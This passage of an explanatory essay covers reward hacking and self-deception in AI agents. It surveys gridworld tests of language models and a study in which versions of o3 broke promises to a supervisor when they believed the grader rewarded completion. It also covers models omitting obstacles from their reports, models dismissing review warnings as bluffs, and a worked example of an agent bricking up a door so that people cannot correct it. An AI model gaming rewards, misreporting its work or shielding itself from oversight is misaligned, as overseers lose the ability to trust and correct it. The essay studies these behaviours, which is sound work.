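*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small simulated grids for studying such failures. In some of them, the agent receives a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The paper acknowledges that this can seem unfair, because the agent is judged by a score it never sees. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grids to text and tested four language models on them.

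Tomato Watering is the grid closest to a delusion box. The agent is meant to water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes them all appear watered.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Three of the models got more reward than their watering earned, but none came close to the maximum observable reward of about 55, which would have required exploiting the bucket fully. The prompts showed the grid, identified the agent and listed the available actions, but didn't explain the goal or what the bucket did. A model that believed the altered grid would have had a false map of the tomatoes, but it could have acquired that map by accident. It would have falsified its map only if it went to the bucket, or stayed there, because of the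 false picture.

Çağatan and Zhao found a clear false belief in a different grid, which tests whether an agent will avoid a tile that can shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the tile for something to collect and walked into it. When the shutdown came, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Its hidden score was high (41.3) because it hadn't avoided the shutdown, but its observed reward was −1.6. The false belief was an honest mistake and did not increase the model's observed reward.

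Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids. In one, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 on that grid, but a hidden score of only about 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and rewards for varied behaviour didn't fix the problem. Tomato Watering wasn't among the four grids, so the training doesn't show whether reward would teach a model to seek out the bucket.

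Training on a simpler grid came closer to rewarding a false belief. The agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for each step. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. Drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering, so training strengthened the mistake. The same thing happened with a 7-billion-parameter model, and only one run with 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal reliably.

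The reward here depended on what the models did, so a model that recognised the water and walked in anyway would have scored just as well. The case is therefore closer to a useful false belief favoured by evolution than to an agent that scores its own beliefs. It does show how wishful thinking could take hold in a language model, because the same network reads the grid and chooses the move, and reward adjusts all of it. The network has no counterpart to the barrier that keeps reward out of Dreamer's world model.

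### Reports that leave out obstacles

A misleading report is weaker evidence of a false map than any of these experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception".

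A model that doesn't report a missing file may still know that the file is missing, in which case the user has the false belief. OpenAI also said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models usually had the information, because telling a model to report obstacles wouldn't help if it believed there were none. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, since the instructions might also have made the models check their work more carefully. A model's next actions would be more informative than its report, because a model that works around the missing file knows it isn't there.

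### Whether reward becomes the goal

Whether more capable agents would want to falsify their maps depends on whether training leads them to value their own reward or beliefs, or to value things in the world, such as clean floors.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* holds that reward shapes an agent's values without usually becoming its main goal. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Some theorems prove that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume the agent tries every option. A person can avoid cocaine without ever trying it, and Turner argues that a robot that has learned to tidy would similarly leave its reward button alone.

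This defence requires the agent to understand the button before trying it, so Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. Metoyer's agents could use the reset from their first random steps, and they had no model for predicting the effects of their actions.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The stronger objection for current systems is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In a note added in 2025, Turner accepts that he overlooked this and says the question is empirical.

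Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that hadn't yet included safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task.

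| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This is hard to explain if training only strengthened habits of doing the task, because the two copies of each model differed in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, also cites an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5 behaved differently and earned less reward in training when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader.

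These results show that training can make a model care what its grader wants, but they don't quite meet Turner's definition. Breaking the promise also completes the task, so the model didn't have to choose reward over completion. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another reason, such as to avoid being changed. In either case, the model benefits from an accurate map of the grader. The researchers supplied the false beliefs in this experiment, and the model acted on them as if they were true.

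*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test on the same training run. The prompt gives an instruction and a hint that a different answer will earn a reward. The later version of the model followed the hint more often than the earlier one. It ignored the hint when the number was labelled as a cost instead of a reward, and it could decode the hint from a deliberately obscure programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, often after persuading itself that the warning was a bluff.

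That last step looks like wishful thinking, since the belief made the rewarded answer seem safe. But the model may have been right to doubt the warning in an artificial test, and its reasoning covered many possible readings of the situation. To show that the reward motivated the belief, an experiment would need to vary the reward while holding the evidence for the warning fixed, then check whether the model's estimate of the chance of review changed.

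A commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would be unlikely to expose itself for such a small reward. The reply was that the model might not expect serious consequences from being caught, so the test can't show why it seeks reward. The finished version of o3 followed the hint less often, which suggests that safety training removed or masked some of the tendency.

### When desires attach to things in the world

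In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes considers agents that plan with an explicit world model. He pictures a demon in the agent's head that edits its desires without understanding the world. When a reward is larger or smaller than the agent expected, the demon makes whatever the agent is thinking about more or less desirable. The desires therefore attach to concepts in the agent's model, such as food, friendship or a tidy room.

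Once the agent knows about its own reward signal, that too is a concept it could come to desire. Byrnes separates a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, and expects something similar from this kind of learning. Three considerations affect how strong the drive becomes:

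- **Timing.** If credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to receive much of it.
- **Finders keepers.** Once a desire predicts a reward accurately, the reward is no longer a surprise and the demon has nothing to edit.
- **Priors.** Learning may favour simple patterns in the agent's sensory input over abstract concepts.

Suppose a robot has learned to expect the reward of 10 it gets for each tidy room. It then discovers that a counter in its memory also rises by 10 each time. The surprise, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, is 10 − 10 = 0, so the robot learns about the counter without coming to want a higher number on it.

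This protection lasts only until the robot tries the counter. If it sets the counter to 1,000 while expecting 10, the surprise is 990, and the robot is thinking about the counter at the time. Timing doesn't protect it either, because the decision to change the counter comes just before the reward. Byrnes's account explains why an agent might never start to wirehead, but gives less reason to think it would stop once it had started. Cohen's argument that a capable agent will test the source of its reward directly challenges this account. Byrnes says only that a robot might or might not want to seize a remote control for its reward, and he suggests using interpretability tools to find the reward signal in the agent's model and fix its desirability at neutral.

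The bias towards simple sensory patterns is more directly relevant to map falsification, because a photograph can satisfy a desire to see a clean floor. Byrnes isn't sure how strong such a bias is. If it is strong, an agent could have desires about its world model and still want the wrong thing in it, such as the sight of a clean floor rather than a clean floor.

He also thinks the human brain selects thoughts, as well as actions, by how desirable they are. An agent built this way might mislead itself by dwelling on the thought that its cellar is dry and avoiding the thought of checking. Its predictive model would still learn from what it observed, so it would correct the mistake if it saw a flood. But if the agent could choose not to look, it might never find out.

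### Would a wireheaded agent be inert?

According to AISafety.info, wireheading might be harmless if the AI then did nothing else, but it could be a serious problem if a powerful AI acted to stop people from ending the wireheading.

The argument that such an agent would be harmless is that once it has the highest possible score, it has nothing to gain by acting. Designers would discard it, much as natural selection removes animals that prefer a drug to food. But this argument holds only if the agent cares about nothing except its present score or has overwritten its whole evaluation of the future with a constant. If it still adds up scores over later steps, and someone might restore the accurate score, it has something to lose.

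Suppose a belief-scoring agent can either pump out a flooded cellar and score 0.6 a day, or make itself believe the cellar is dry and score 1 a day. If it deceives itself, there is a 5 per cent chance each day that the owner opens the cellar door and shows it the water, after which it scores 0. The agent could prevent this by first spending ten days bricking up the door, during which it scores nothing.

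| Plan | Total over 10 days | Total over 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump honestly | 6 | 60 |
| Falsify the map and leave the door | 7.6 | 18.9 |
| Brick up the door, then falsify the map | 0 | 90 |

Looking further ahead makes an agent more dangerous if it can protect its delusion. An agent that looks 10 days ahead falsifies its map and leaves the delusion unprotected, while one that looks 100 days ahead bricks up the door before falsifying its map. If it had no way to block the door, the longer horizon would improve its behavior, and it would pump honestly because it would lose too much if it were discovered.

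The agent also needs an accurate map while it makes these plans, because it has to know about the cellar door, the owner's habits and what would change its own mind. Once it believes that the cellar is dry, it expects anyone who opens the door to find a dry floor, so it has no reason to keep the owner out. An agent that falsifies its map would do most of the work of protecting its false belief before adopting it. If it did nothing harmful afterwards, that wouldn't show that it had been harmless earlier.

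An agent that tampers only with its reward has no such limit. It knows what it has done and can keep watching for threats, which is why Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser comes to value its own survival. The fear that an agent will guard its wireheading indefinitely applies best to this case. To guard a false belief in the same way, an agent would have to keep an accurate record, in some part of itself, of the evidence to avoid, as the clips in the satire did when they destroyed the relay from Sirius.

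A deluded agent could also do harm without guarding anything. If it controls a cellar's electricity as well as its pump, and wrongly believes the cellar is dry, it may switch on the power while the cellar is full of water. It would be acting competently on that belief, and people would have good reason to trust the rest of its map.

The experiments provide little evidence about self-protection. The models that graded themselves faced a new question every round and couldn't lose the ability to grade themselves. Metoyer's agents always had the reset available. The shutdown tile did give language models something to avoid, but the model that accepted shutdown most readily had mistaken the tile for an object.

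If developers keep the agents that seem to work well and discard the rest, they will probably remove agents that stop working altogether but keep those that tamper where nobody checks. Llama gave its own summaries 0.95 when they were worth 0.05, so anyone who measured their quality independently would discard the model, while anyone who relied on its grades would keep it. Mistral's inflated arithmetic grades would be harder to notice, because three quarters of its answers were right. A model that cares only about its grader's approval may be impossible to identify while the grader rewards what the designers want, since it then behaves just like a model that shares their aims. Penalizing tampering also works only where someone can detect it. Metoyer could penalize each reset only because he could count them.
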